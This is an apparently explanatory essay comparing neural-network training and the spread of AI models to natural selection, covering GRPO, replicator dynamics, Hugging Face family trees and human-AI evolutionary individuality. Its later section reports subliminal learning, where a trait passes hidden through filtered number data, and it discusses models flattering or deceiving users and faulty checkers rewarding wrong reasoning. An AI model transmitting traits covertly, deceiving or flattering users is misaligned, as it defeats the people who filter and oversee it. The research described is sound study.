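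Even where all the assumptions hold, the proof doesn't show that gradient descent is selection among many competitors. The evolutionary procedure also has only one network at a time, and Whitelam and colleagues point out that "a population of individuals is not required". One could call the old network and its mutant a population of two in which only one survives, which would be a borderline case of natural selection. The evolutionary procedure also fits Arthur's idea of cumulative selection, since the changes are random, versions with a low error tend to last longer, and a small mutation leaves the network about as durable as before.

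Random mutation followed by selection may change a network along the same path, on average, as gradient descent. But gradient descent calculates which direction reduces the error, so it never produces the worse variants that selection would eliminate. Natural selection is defined by what causes the change, so following the same average path isn't enough to make gradient descent a form of it.

Despite the equivalence, calculating the slope is much more efficient than testing random mutations. The length of a typical mutation grows with the square root of the number of weights, so in a network with 7,489 weights it is about 87σ. With the strictest test, the average progress per attempt is only 0.4σ, so nearly all the movement is sideways. With a billion weights, a typical mutation would be about 32,000σ long for the same progress.

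### Evolution as a kind of learning

A different line of work, associated with the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, tries to explain evolution using learning theory. Watson, Mills and colleagues set out the programme in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015). A network can learn by changing a connection at random and keeping the change if the output improves, or by calculating the right change from the error. They argue that the direction of improvement is the same either way, at least in the limit where each change affects one connection at a time. Natural selection acting on the connections between genes should then be able to do what learning does in a neural network.

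Watson and colleagues are mainly interested in how evolution could improve its own ability to evolve. If the environment repeatedly favours animals in which two genes are active together, selection will favour mutations that strengthen the connection between those genes, so that they tend to vary together. This resembles a rule of learning in the brain, often summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together". Networks with such connections can produce new patterns that share the structure of the old ones, and so do well at tasks they weren't trained on. Watson and colleagues infer that evolved patterns of development could likewise supply useful variation in new environments, without foresight.

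This is an equivalence between algorithms, and the evolutionary algorithm still involves a population. Watson and colleagues also apply the idea to ecosystems, whose species might become organised like the units of a network. But they deny that this makes an ecosystem a unit of selection, because that would require a population of ecosystems with heritable characteristics. By the same standard, a network that learns is not a unit of selection either. *Design for an Individual*, a later paper in the same programme, calls the ability to replicate independently "the most fundamental property of a Darwinian unit".

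In *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (2022), Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues claim that replication and natural selection emerge from the dynamics of learning. If they are right, natural selection is one kind of learning, but it wouldn't follow that all learning is natural selection.

Others doubt that evolution resembles this sort of learning so closely. *Evolution is driven by natural autoencoding* argues that evolution doesn't calculate fitness or minimise an error measure, but simply preserves interactions that keep repeating. This is a fair description of natural selection among wild moths, but using an explicit criterion can't disqualify gradient descent as a form of selection, because pigeon breeders use one too and breeding is still selection.

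### Selection among answers

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is closer to selection. The network tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, the network produces a group of answers to the same question, and a checker gives each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not (*VeriGate*, 2026). The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable.

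If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the network learns nothing from the question. The same thing happened to the population with no variation. Gradient descent still changes the weights, but the changes now depend on differences among the answers.

The natural comparison is with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the share of each type in a population changes. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write it as follows:

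rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × [u(a) − ū]

Here π(a) is the share of type a, u(a) is its payoff, and ū is the population's average payoff. A type's share grows if its payoff is above average, and it grows faster if the type is already common. In reinforcement learning, π(a) is the probability that the network gives answer a, and u(a) is that answer's score.

Suppose a network can give only two answers to a question. Answer A scores 1 and has a probability of 0.2, and answer B scores 0 and has a probability of 0.8. The average score is 0.2, so under the replicator equation the probability of A rises at a rate of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16. If A and B were strains of bacteria, with A making up 20 per cent of the cells and having a growth rate one unit higher than B's, A's share would rise at the same rate.

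Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't quite follow this equation. The network usually gives each answer a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. When gradient descent adjusts the raw scores, each adjustment is multiplied once more by the probability of the answer. With two answers, if p is the probability of A, the replicator equation gives a rate of p(1 − p), and the ordinary method gives 2p²(1 − p)²:

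| Probability of the better answer | Rate under the replicator equation | Rate under the ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

The ordinary method is half as fast as the replicator equation when the two answers are equally common, but about fifty times slower when the better one is rare. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that natural gradient ascent recovers the replicator equation. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not the underlying numbers. Hennes and colleagues get the same result by changing one line of the ordinary method so that it skips the softmax when calculating the adjustment.

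They show why this matters with a simple guessing game. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner wins by matching, and also has a third option that always loses. Under the ordinary method, the probability of playing tails is so low by the time the opponent switches that it recovers very slowly, and the total loss compared with always playing tails grows in proportion to the length of the game. With a method based on replicator dynamics, that total stays constant however long the game is.

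### What the checker favours

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies the comparison to GRPO with unreliable checkers. It groups a model's answers into recurring ways of reasoning and derives a replicator-style equation for their shares, which it calls a natural-selection flow. The outcome depends on J, the proportion of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the proportion of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, J is 0.6 and the wrong ways of reasoning die out. If it accepts 40 per cent of correct answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, J is −0.2 and the wrong ones take over. At J = 0, neither kind has an advantage. The equation is a simplification, though controlled experiments supported it. As in breeding, whatever meets the criterion in practice spreads, even if the breeder intended something else.

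Good answers can also become rarer. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) tracked lines of reasoning that led to correct answers through 300 steps of GRPO. The common ones became more probable and the rare ones less probable. One possible reason is the extra factor in the ordinary method. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.15. The replicator equation increases both correct answers' probabilities by the same percentage, but the ordinary method reduces the rarer one's because the common one gains so much more. Another possible reason is sampling, since a way of reasoning that never appears in the sampled group can't be rewarded.

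Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training produces anything new. If it only shifts probability among answers the network could already give, it resembles de Vries's sieve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes one group of researchers who hold that training by reward makes a model more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve, and another who have found occasional correct solutions that were beyond the original model. The paper argues that both are right about different stages, because training first strengthens answers that are already probable and, if it goes on long enough, can begin to raise the probability of improbable but promising ones. If so, early training works mostly as a sieve, and only prolonged training can build on its own results.

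Training by reward is trial-and-error learning, not natural selection. In all these cases, training makes behaviours of one network more or less common, and no network leaves more copies than another. The answers don't reproduce either. An answer given today is not the parent of a similar answer given tomorrow, because the network produces both, with its weights changed by training in between. If answer A fails to appear in a group of eight, the network can still produce it next time, so it hasn't gone extinct. Because all the answers depend on the same weights, rewarding an answer to one question can also change the answers to quite different questions.

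### Subnetworks as competitors

Someone could reply that the population is inside the network. A large network contains many subnetworks, or groups of connected units. Training strengthens some and weakens others, so perhaps they are competing and training selects the fittest.

A small example shows why this idea is attractive. Suppose a network has two pathways, each of which multiplies its input by two weights in a row. The network adds the two results, and the correct output is 1. The input to pathway A is 2 and the input to pathway B is 1. All four weights start at 0.1, so A contributes 0.02 to the output and B contributes 0.01. The error is half the square of the difference between the output and 1. The slope of the error with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight in the same pathway, so the larger a pathway's weights are, the faster they grow. If gradient descent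 takes very small steps, A's weights grow at twice the percentage rate of B's. When the output reaches 1, A contributes 0.93 and B contributes 0.07, and growth stops because no error is left.

This is much like two strains of bacteria competing for limited food. Each pathway grows in proportion to its size, but the more effective one grows faster and leaves less error for the other to reduce. In this example, the pathways meet the tests of variation and competition, and the difference in effectiveness causes the difference in growth.

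But pathway A has grown without reproducing. Its two weights have increased almost sevenfold, from 0.1 to 0.68, but the network still has only two pathways. A strain of bacteria that increases sevenfold has seven times as many cells, each of which can mutate separately and pass the mutation on. Enlarging a weight adds no new individuals in which the next improvement could arise.

It is also unclear how to count subnetworks. The pathways in the example are separate, but in a real network one weight can belong to an enormous number of overlapping groups. A set of 90 weights has about 10²⁷ subsets. Most of these groups can't strengthen or weaken without changing others, and none can replicate independently, which *Design for an Individual* requires of a Darwinian unit. Even the cells of a body are closer to being a population, because they divide.

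A network could contain a true population if patterns in one part were copied to other parts, with occasional errors, and some patterns were copied more often than others. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* describes Darwinian neurodynamics, a research programme that explores how something like this might happen in groups of brain cells. But ordinary gradient descent adjusts each weight in place and doesn't copy groups of weights between parts of a network.

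### How a single run fares on the tests

The seven tests for natural selection give different results for the network itself and for the answers it gives during reinforcement learning:

| Test | The network during gradient descent | Answers during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Fails, because there is only one network | Passes loosely, if each possible answer counts as a type and its probability as its share |
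| Variation | Fails, because there is one set of weights at a time | Passes as long as the answers receive different scores |
| Reproduction | Fails, because each version has exactly one successor | Fails, because answers become more probable without producing other answers |
| Heredity | Each version resembles the one before, but there are no other lineages for comparison | Fails strictly, because later answers resemble earlier ones without descending from them |
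| Cause | Does not apply, because there are no differences in reproduction to explain | Differences in score do cause the changes in probability |
| Competition | Fails, because no other network is present | Passes, because the probabilities must add up to 1 |
| Accumulation | Passes, because each step starts from the weights that the last one left | Passes in principle, though how much is new is disputed |

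A single training run is therefore not natural selection, even of the minimal kind. It passes only the test of accumulation, which is why its products can be as intricate as those of evolution. "Selection among behaviours" is a reasonable name for reinforcement learning, as long as readers do not take it to mean selection among networks. Because a run does not select among networks, it does not strengthen a tendency just because that tendency would lead people to make more copies of the network. It strengthens the tendency only if the tendency lowers the error or earns a higher reward, or is a side effect of something that does.

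## What counts as an individual and a population

Millions of trained models exist at once. People copy some of them far more often than others, and many new models start from the weights of older ones. Whether this is natural selection depends on what counts as an individual. Suppose a company replaces one model with another while a million copies are running. If each running copy is an individual, that could be a million deaths and a million births. If each model is an individual, it could be one of each. If the product is the individual, there may be no death at all, because it stays on sale under the same name.

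### Six candidates

At least six things could be the individual that reproduces. The most obvious is the particular set of weights stored in a model's weight file. Someone can copy these weights unchanged, or fine-tune them and save the result as a new model.

A running instance leaves no offspring, because new instances come from the stored file, much as worker bees come from the queen and not from older workers. Whatever an instance picks up in conversation is lost when the instance ends, unless other software saves it.

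An agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. It usually has written instructions, called prompts, and often files of notes that serve as its memory. Anyone with access can copy all of these parts together, so two agents with identical weights can still differ in ways that their copies inherit.

A product version is what customers know by name, such as a particular release of a chatbot. It may combine several models with filters and prompts. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler describes systems that start dozens of models on demand for short tasks, with nothing that persists as a single entity.

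A training recipe is the combination of network layout, data and procedure that produces a model. Recipes spread when engineers publish papers and reuse code, and a new one usually takes parts from many older ones. Drexler contrasts this with animals, whose lineages are genetically isolated, so bats will never inherit the wings that birds evolved.

A company's model line, the succession of its models over the years, can improve and drive rivals out of business without having offspring. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) makes a similar point about human societies in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. One society may replace another, as grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but societies, unlike beehives, do not leave offspring that resemble them.

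| Candidate | How it reproduces | Heritable differences | Unequal reproduction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | People copy it or fine-tune it into a new model | Yes, between different models | Yes | Can form a Darwinian population |
| Running instance | It doesn't; new instances come from the file | None between instances of the same weights | Does not apply | Fails |
| Agent with memory and prompts | People or programs copy the package | Yes, in notes and prompts as well as weights | Yes, if some agents are copied more than others | Can form a Darwinian population |
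| Product version | Developers base the next version on it | Yes | Little, since most versions have one successor or none | Marginal |
| Training recipe | Engineers reuse it, often in part | Yes | Yes | A population with tangled ancestry |
| Company's model line | Rarely, as when staff leave to found a rival | Yes | Hardly any | Mostly persists instead of reproducing |

Selection can act on more than one kind of unit at the same time. Bee colonies reproduce, and so do individual bees and their cells. The choice of unit matters because each kind passes different things to its offspring. Selection among agents could spread a useful note without changing any weights, and selection among recipes could make two models similar even though neither descends from the other.

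### A million copies of one model

Botanists have a similar counting problem with plants that multiply without sex. Strawberries and violets send out runners that take root and become new plants, and the runners break easily, leaving the plants separate. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, asks whether this is one individual growing or a parent reproducing, and whether people may choose either description. The ecologist John Harper distinguished the possibilities by calling each plant or trunk a ramet, and all the ramets that grew from one fertilised egg a genet, or genetic individual. A grove of aspens can be a single genet.

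Many dandelions produce seeds without fertilisation, so the seedlings are genetic copies of the parent. In 1977 the biologist Daniel Janzen proposed treating all the dandelions in such a clone as one large evolutionary individual made up of scattered plants. By the same reasoning, a million instances of a model are one individual, and starting another thousand is growth rather than reproduction.

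The right way to count individuals can depend on the purpose of the count. Godfrey-Smith remarks that identical twins deserve two votes in an election but perhaps form a single unit in another sense. Similarly, someone planning a data centre should count every instance of a model, but natural selection depends on whether the copies differ in anything they can pass on.

Members of a biological clone probably differ a little. Loxdale (2003), in *Rapid changes in clonal lines*, suggests that each might prove genetically distinct if biologists examined enough of the genome. Janzen's view assumes faithful copying, but selection can act on any mutations that have built up within a dandelion clone. Copies of a weight file normally match in every number, so Janzen's view fits them better than it fits dandelions.

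If all instances are identical, the covariance between a trait and reproductive success in the Price equation is zero, even if one customer starts ten thousand instances and another starts ten. It can stay zero even when the instances learn from experience. In what Drexler calls fleet learning, a developer gathers experience from many instances and updates the weights for all of them, so they stay identical.

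Suppose two different models, A and B, each have half a million running instances. A year later there are 900,000 of A and 100,000 of B, because users find A's answers more helpful. A has spread because of one of its traits. As with the aspens, whether A has reproduced or grown depends partly on how we define those words. But extra instances of A on a company's servers produce no new variants, unlike the extra cells of a spreading strain of bacteria. Downloaded copies of A are more like offspring than growth, because anyone who has the file can fine-tune it into a new variant.

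### Copying by outside machinery

A weight file needs a person or a program to copy it, so its reproduction is scaffolded, meaning that it relies on something outside the file, as a virus relies on its host cell. Viruses evolve quickly despite this dependence.

*Scaffolded Development* (Griesemer 2013) defends a stricter idea of reproduction that requires material overlap, meaning that the offspring contains some of the parent's own matter, as when a cell divides. Downloading a model would fail this test, because no part of the first computer ends up in the second. Godfrey-Smith objected that retroviruses and prions would fail it too. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way, so new prions consist of protein that was already there rather than matter from the original prion. HIV, a retrovirus, has repeatedly evolved resistance to drugs, so a definition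 of reproduction that excludes it seems too narrow for the study of natural selection.

Rainey reports an experiment in which researchers supplied nearly everything from outside. They used two strains of a bacterium that differed only in the protein that made them glow, one red and the other green. A mixture of equal parts looked yellow. The researchers put mixtures into 60 small wells and, every 48 hours, chose 30 mixtures to reproduce. They moved two samples of about 100 cells each from every chosen mixture into separate fresh wells and discarded the other 30 mixtures.

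In one version, the researchers chose the 30 wells at random, and after 35 rounds every community was green because green cells grow faster. In the other, they chose the wells closest to yellow, and the communities stayed yellow. Selection among communities had overcome selection among cells, even though the communities could reproduce only through the researchers' equipment.

The researchers set the criterion, so this was breeding, but outside machinery doesn't have to involve people. Rainey also imagines a pond where a mat of bacteria grows around each reed. When a mat gets too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat drift over and colonise the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its cells came from, so the spacing of the reeds and the movement of cells between them give the mats a simple form of reproduction.

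Rainey expects selection to reduce this kind of dependence over time. Suppose only one offspring community in ten resembles its parent. Then a mutant red cell arises that interacts more readily with green cells, and half of its community's offspring resemble their parent. That community's descendants would soon replace the others. In mathematical models of this process, the resemblance between parents and offspring lasted after the outside machinery was gone.

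For AI models, the outside machinery consists mainly of data centres, download sites and the people who run them. Models that need this machinery can still form a Darwinian population, but their dependence lets its owners influence which models reproduce.

### How one model becomes many

Once a developer publishes a base model, a hospital can fine-tune it on medical notes while a hobbyist fine-tunes it on fantasy novels. The two branches then accumulate separate changes. They can also recombine, because people sometimes merge models. The simplest method is to average the weights of two models with the same layout.

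Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models on it and reconstructed their family trees. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. The base model had eighteen children: five fine-tunes and thirteen copies with rounded-off weights. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children. Some other families went back nearly 40 generations.

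Reproduction is extremely unequal. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent model and a fine-tuned child, and about 120 million pairs of siblings. A fine-tuned model therefore has about 1,250 siblings on average, so some parents must have well over a thousand children. At least roughly nine in ten models have no recorded fine-tuned child.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by treating each model's metadata, a short record of things like its licence, task and languages, as its DNA. They scored each pair of records from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions), giving rare terms more weight. Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random, so there is heredity of a kind. But two siblings usually resembled each other more than either resembled their parent.

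Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose a parent's record has 100 entries and each child changes ten at random. Parent and child then share 90 entries, but two siblings share only about 81, since they have mostly changed different ones. If eight of the ten changes are the same in every child, siblings share about 96. Laufer and colleagues concluded that the changes are fast and directed.

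Part of this may come from how the metadata is recorded. The metadata includes a tag naming the parent model. Siblings share this tag, but the parent lacks it, so it would make siblings look more alike unless the analysis left it out. Software that fills in the records automatically could have the same effect.

The individual traits do show clear directions:

- **Licences.** Parent and child had different licences in 15 per cent of 320,065 cases, and the changes ran mostly from restrictive to permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence, which forbids some uses and has to accompany every derived model, most often gave way to licences without such conditions. Laufer and colleagues could arrange the 20 commonest licences in an order that 84 per cent of the changes followed. Random changes would fit any order only about half the time.
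- **Languages.** Base models tend to list many languages, and their descendants list fewer, increasingly just English.
- **Tasks.** The listed task changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of the changes followed a single order, broadly from basic processing of text or speech towards more specialised uses.
- **Documentation.** A parent's description was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derived models had descriptions with wording that marked them as automatically generated.

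Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. That may be right, but the trends are not evidence of selection. They were measured by comparing children with their own parents, so they belong to the inheritance term of the Price equation, not to the covariance between a trait and the number of descendants. The same trends could occur if every model had exactly one child. Evidence of selection for permissive licences would have to show that models with such licences have more children, and that the licence is part of the reason.

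Metadata is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. A person can change a model's licence without changing its weights. The family trees include only the relationships that uploaders recorded, so different sizes of the same developer's model often count as separate families. The study is good evidence for lineages, resemblance and very unequal reproduction, but it doesn't show which traits cause the inequality.

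Merging makes the family trees harder to interpret. Laufer and colleagues compare a merged model to the child of two parents. Merges were still much rarer than other ways of deriving a model, but if they become common, nearly all the models on the site could belong to one family. Someone may be able to merge two branches of models long after they separated, whereas animal species that have been apart for long enough can no longer interbreed.

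### Whether selection acts on whole systems

Drexler thinks comparing AI systems to evolved creatures is misleading. In machine learning, he writes, "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures". Training sets the parameters, which include the weights, and engineers keep the architectures (network layouts), training procedures and data that give good results. None of these steps selects for a system's own survival. He adds that even a poor intermediate version of a network provides information about how to improve it, while a failed organism contributes nothing.

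In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Drexler's sentence to argue that a deployed model has no interests of its own. A moth with deceptive wing markings knows nothing about deception, but its genes spread if the markings fool predators. According to Boudry, nothing comparable happens when a language model deceives someone, because whether the model spreads does not depend on whether the deception works.

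Drexler is right about training runs, which involve no competing networks, and Boudry's point holds for a single instance, whose success in one conversation gives it no offspring. Their argument is weaker for sets of weights. Some models on Hugging Face have more than a thousand children and most have none, so whole models differ in reproduction. If people prefer to build on models that flatter them, flattery affects which weights have descendants. This can happen even if no training objective includes survival, since selection in moths also works without one.

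Drexler's own analogy allows for selection among whole systems. He says that developers deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, and he compares this to breeding dogs and cattle. Breeders choose among whole animals, so his objection is better understood as a claim about the selection criterion, which is usefulness and appeal to people instead of survival in the wild.

On that reading, much of the objection still holds. High intelligence alone is not a reason to expect a drive for self-preservation, because the processes that produce capable models mostly reward performing tasks. A system assembled afresh for each task is also a poor candidate for a unit of selection because it leaves no offspring, though its component models and the recipe for combining them may. The objection gives a reason to expect different traits in a population under human control, but it does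 not show that AI models can't form a Darwinian population.

### A human and an AI as one individual

The unit of selection might also be a person and an AI system combined. Plant and animal cells descend from a similar merger of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. Biologists call such a merger a transition in individuality, because things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole.

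Rainey proposed in 2023 that a simple rule could start such a transition. Everyone would have an AI device that learns from its owner, and the contents of the parents' devices would go onto a new device for each child. The devices don't reproduce by themselves, so the rule would supply reproduction, as the researchers did for the bacteria. Human-device pairs would then vary, have offspring and resemble their parents. If the pairing affected how many children people had, natural selection could act on the pairs, and Rainey expects the partners to become more dependent on each other.

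He considers the objection that one could say the same about hammers, which people also make, depend on and pass down. He answers that a hammer hardly responds to its user, whereas an AI device can learn from a person and prompt immediate action, so person and device could adapt to each other much faster.

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 journal article. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they suggest that humans could become parts of an entity that AI coordinates. Humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Rainey and Hochberg cite several early signs, including AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners, the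 feedback between people and the systems they train, and growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

Dependence alone would not be enough. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, requires that variation, reproduction and heredity all operate at the level of the combination, and distinguishes three routes:

1. AI systems persist and influence which humans reproduce, but do not reproduce themselves. Rainey places today's language models here and calls their condition "persistence without descent". The combination has no offspring, so it is not yet an individual in the evolutionary sense.
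2. AI systems form lineages of their own and enter lasting partnerships with humans, as the two microbes did.
3. Children reliably inherit AI systems derived from those of their parents. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate.

The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is setting out conditions, not predicting that anyone will meet them. The third route seems far from meeting them. Rainey says humans and their gut microbes would be a unit of selection if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and never picked up others later. But most children get their AI from a company, with the same weights as everyone else's, so the AI half of each pair varies little. Parents can hand down accounts, settings and stored data, but the model is likely to be obsolete long before the child has children.

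Businesses might reach that point sooner, because they do not have to wait for human generations. Rainey notes that firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held all of a firm's routines, knowledge and decision-making, someone could copy it to a new site, where it could recruit new staff. The new firm would resemble the old one, and competition could favour the combinations of AI system and staff that produce the most offspring. Employees might then keep their jobs to the extent that they go along with the system's routines.

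The consequences for people are uncertain. Parts of a larger individual usually lose independence, and Rainey warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up in control. Humans could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organisation. A combination that reproduces as a unit also might not have a single mind, and Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats what would give it one as a separate question.

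## How AI models vary and what they inherit

Copying a weight file reproduces it exactly, so copying alone gives AI models near-perfect heredity but no variation. Variation comes from the changes that people and programs make between copies, and how closely a model resembles its parent depends on how much of the parent those changes preserve.

### How much error heredity can survive

Careless copying can wipe out a population's adaptations. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit for molecules that copy themselves. Suppose the best molecule is a string of L letters, the chance of miscopying any one letter is u, and the best molecule leaves s times as many copies as its mutants do. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, so the best molecule keeps its place in the population only if:

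s × (1 − u)^L > 1

If a string reproduces twice as fast as its mutants (s = 2) and copying makes one error per 1,000 letters, a string of 500 letters produces a perfect copy 61 per cent of the time. It persists because twice 0.61 is more than 1. A string of 1,000 letters produces a perfect copy only 37 per cent of the time, and twice 0.37 is less than 1, so its slower-reproducing mutants replace it. The limit, about 690 letters, is an error threshold like the one in Arthur's combination lock. Beyond it, mutation destroys adaptations faster than selection can preserve them. Virologists have proposed treating HIV with drugs that push its mutation rate over the threshold.

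A high mutation rate also changes which types win. A type on a narrow peak of the fitness landscape has mostly unfit offspring, so a less fit type can replace it if that type's mutants are nearly as fit as their parent. Biologists call this survival of the flattest.

Ordinary copying poses no such danger to weight files, because computers detect and correct errors. Deliberate changes can do more damage. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, rounded every weight of a seven-billion-weight language model to one of 255 values. The original could solve school mathematics problems, but the rounded copy at first solved none, although each of its weights was close to the original's. Developers have less damaging ways of rounding, and many rounded models work well.

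### Channels of inheritance

Copying a model passes on every weight, and fine-tuning changes some or all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. For example, one layer of a network might have a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA builds the correction by multiplying a 4,096 by 8 table by an 8 by 4,096 table, which together hold about 66,000 numbers. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

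When people merge two models by averaging their weights, the child's behaviour may also fall between that of its parents, though nothing guarantees this. Such blending would hinder selection by removing the variation it acts on. If every child is the average of two parents picked at random, the variance of a trait halves in each generation, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten generations. Darwin's critics raised this problem against him, and the discovery that genes pass to offspring whole instead of blending later resolved it. Averaging does not pass weights on whole, so a population that relied on merging would need a large supply of new differences.

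A model can also learn from another model's answers, which developers call distillation. The student model receives none of the teacher model's weights and may have a different layout. Outsiders can do this even when a company keeps its weights secret, because they need only the answers. Distillation lets traits cross between lineages, much as bacteria of different species exchange genes. Sarkar and colleagues used distillation to repair their rounded model, training it to match the original's predictions, and it regained the ability to solve some of the problems.

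Finally, developers reuse data and training code. Two models trained on the same text may share traits even though neither descends from the other. Anyone who wants to show that models inherit a trait has to distinguish this kind of resemblance from resemblance due to descent.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public:

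1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
2. They had the teacher continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They threw out every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 answers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these numbers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

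Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, originally mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent.

One proposed explanation is that a network's weights link unrelated outputs. Making "wolf" more probable also makes certain numbers slightly more probable, and training a student on those numbers makes "wolf" more probable too. These accidental links are specific to a particular set of weights, so the effect should occur only if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so traits can apparently pass unnoticed only between models that share a base model.

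Even between related models, this inheritance is unreliable. The 50.4 per cent figure came from LoRA at rank 32. It was 20.8 per cent at rank 8 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, and the effect vanished when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the opening instruction. Students trained with an instruction beginning "You are ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers when tested with the same instruction, but in 0.9 per cent when tested with Qwen's usual one. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred, and no preference transferred in Llama 3.1, a model from Meta.

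Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA and a poor way to pass on behaviour. This fits their results, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers. LoRA is also one of the most common ways to fine-tune, so subliminal learning could still matter in a population of fine-tuned models. Filtering the training data for visible signs of a trait doesn't reliably prevent a model from acquiring it.

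### Measuring heritability

Biologists often estimate heritability by plotting offspring's trait values against their parents' and taking the slope of the best-fitting straight line. This slope is the covariance between parents and offspring divided by the variance among parents. It ranges from 0, when offspring inherit none of the differences between parents, to 1, when they inherit them in full. In species with two parents, the slope against only one parent is half the heritability, so it has to be doubled. A fine-tuned model has one parent, so its slope doesn't need this correction.

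Researchers could do the same with AI models by choosing a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and giving the same test to a set of base models and the models derived from them. Suppose four base models, the parents, flatter in 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of their answers, and their respective derived models, the children, in 18, 22, 30 and 34 per cent. The slope of the children's rates against the parents' is 0.56. If people then started building mainly on the more flattering parents, raising the parents' average rate by 10 percentage points, the children's average would rise by about 5.6 points.

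Researchers also have to report whether children differ from parents on average, because the slope doesn't show this. In the earlier example in which biased inheritance cancelled selection, the slope was 2/3 and the population still didn't change. In the flattery example, the average is slightly higher for the children (26 per cent) than for the parents (25 per cent).

A bigger difficulty is that people don't assign fine-tuning data at random. Developers who want a charming companion may pick a flattering base model and then train it on flattering conversations, which would make flattery look more heritable than it is. Biologists have the same problem with birds, since parents provide both genes and a nest, and they solve it by swapping eggs between nests. The equivalent for AI would be to fine-tune every base model on every data set and see which differences between the base models remain.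 Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees that show which models to compare, but they measured the models' descriptions, not their behaviour.

### Whether random changes can improve a large network

Mutations in animals are random, and most of those that have any effect are harmful. Random changes may be even more harmful in large networks, where billions of weights have to work together. Kruijssen (2026) writes in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, "For single, monolithic models, mutation is not constructive." Training has already optimized the weights, so a random change can only make them worse.

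The supporting theorem assumes that the environment never changes. As the number of training examples grows, the trained model's error on new cases approaches the lowest error that any setting of its weights could achieve, which no mutation can beat. Kruijssen is mainly interested in changing environments, where a swarm of deliberately mutated models is useful because one of them may suit the new conditions. In tests on artificial problems that involved fitting straight-line relationships, the mutated swarm contained the best model after about 80 per cent of the changes.

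The theorem is sound, but its assumption doesn't hold for language models on most tasks that people care about. Base training minimises the error in predicting text, and the best weights for that need not be the best for solving arithmetic puzzles. Experiments are needed to find out whether better weights lie close enough for a random change to reach them.

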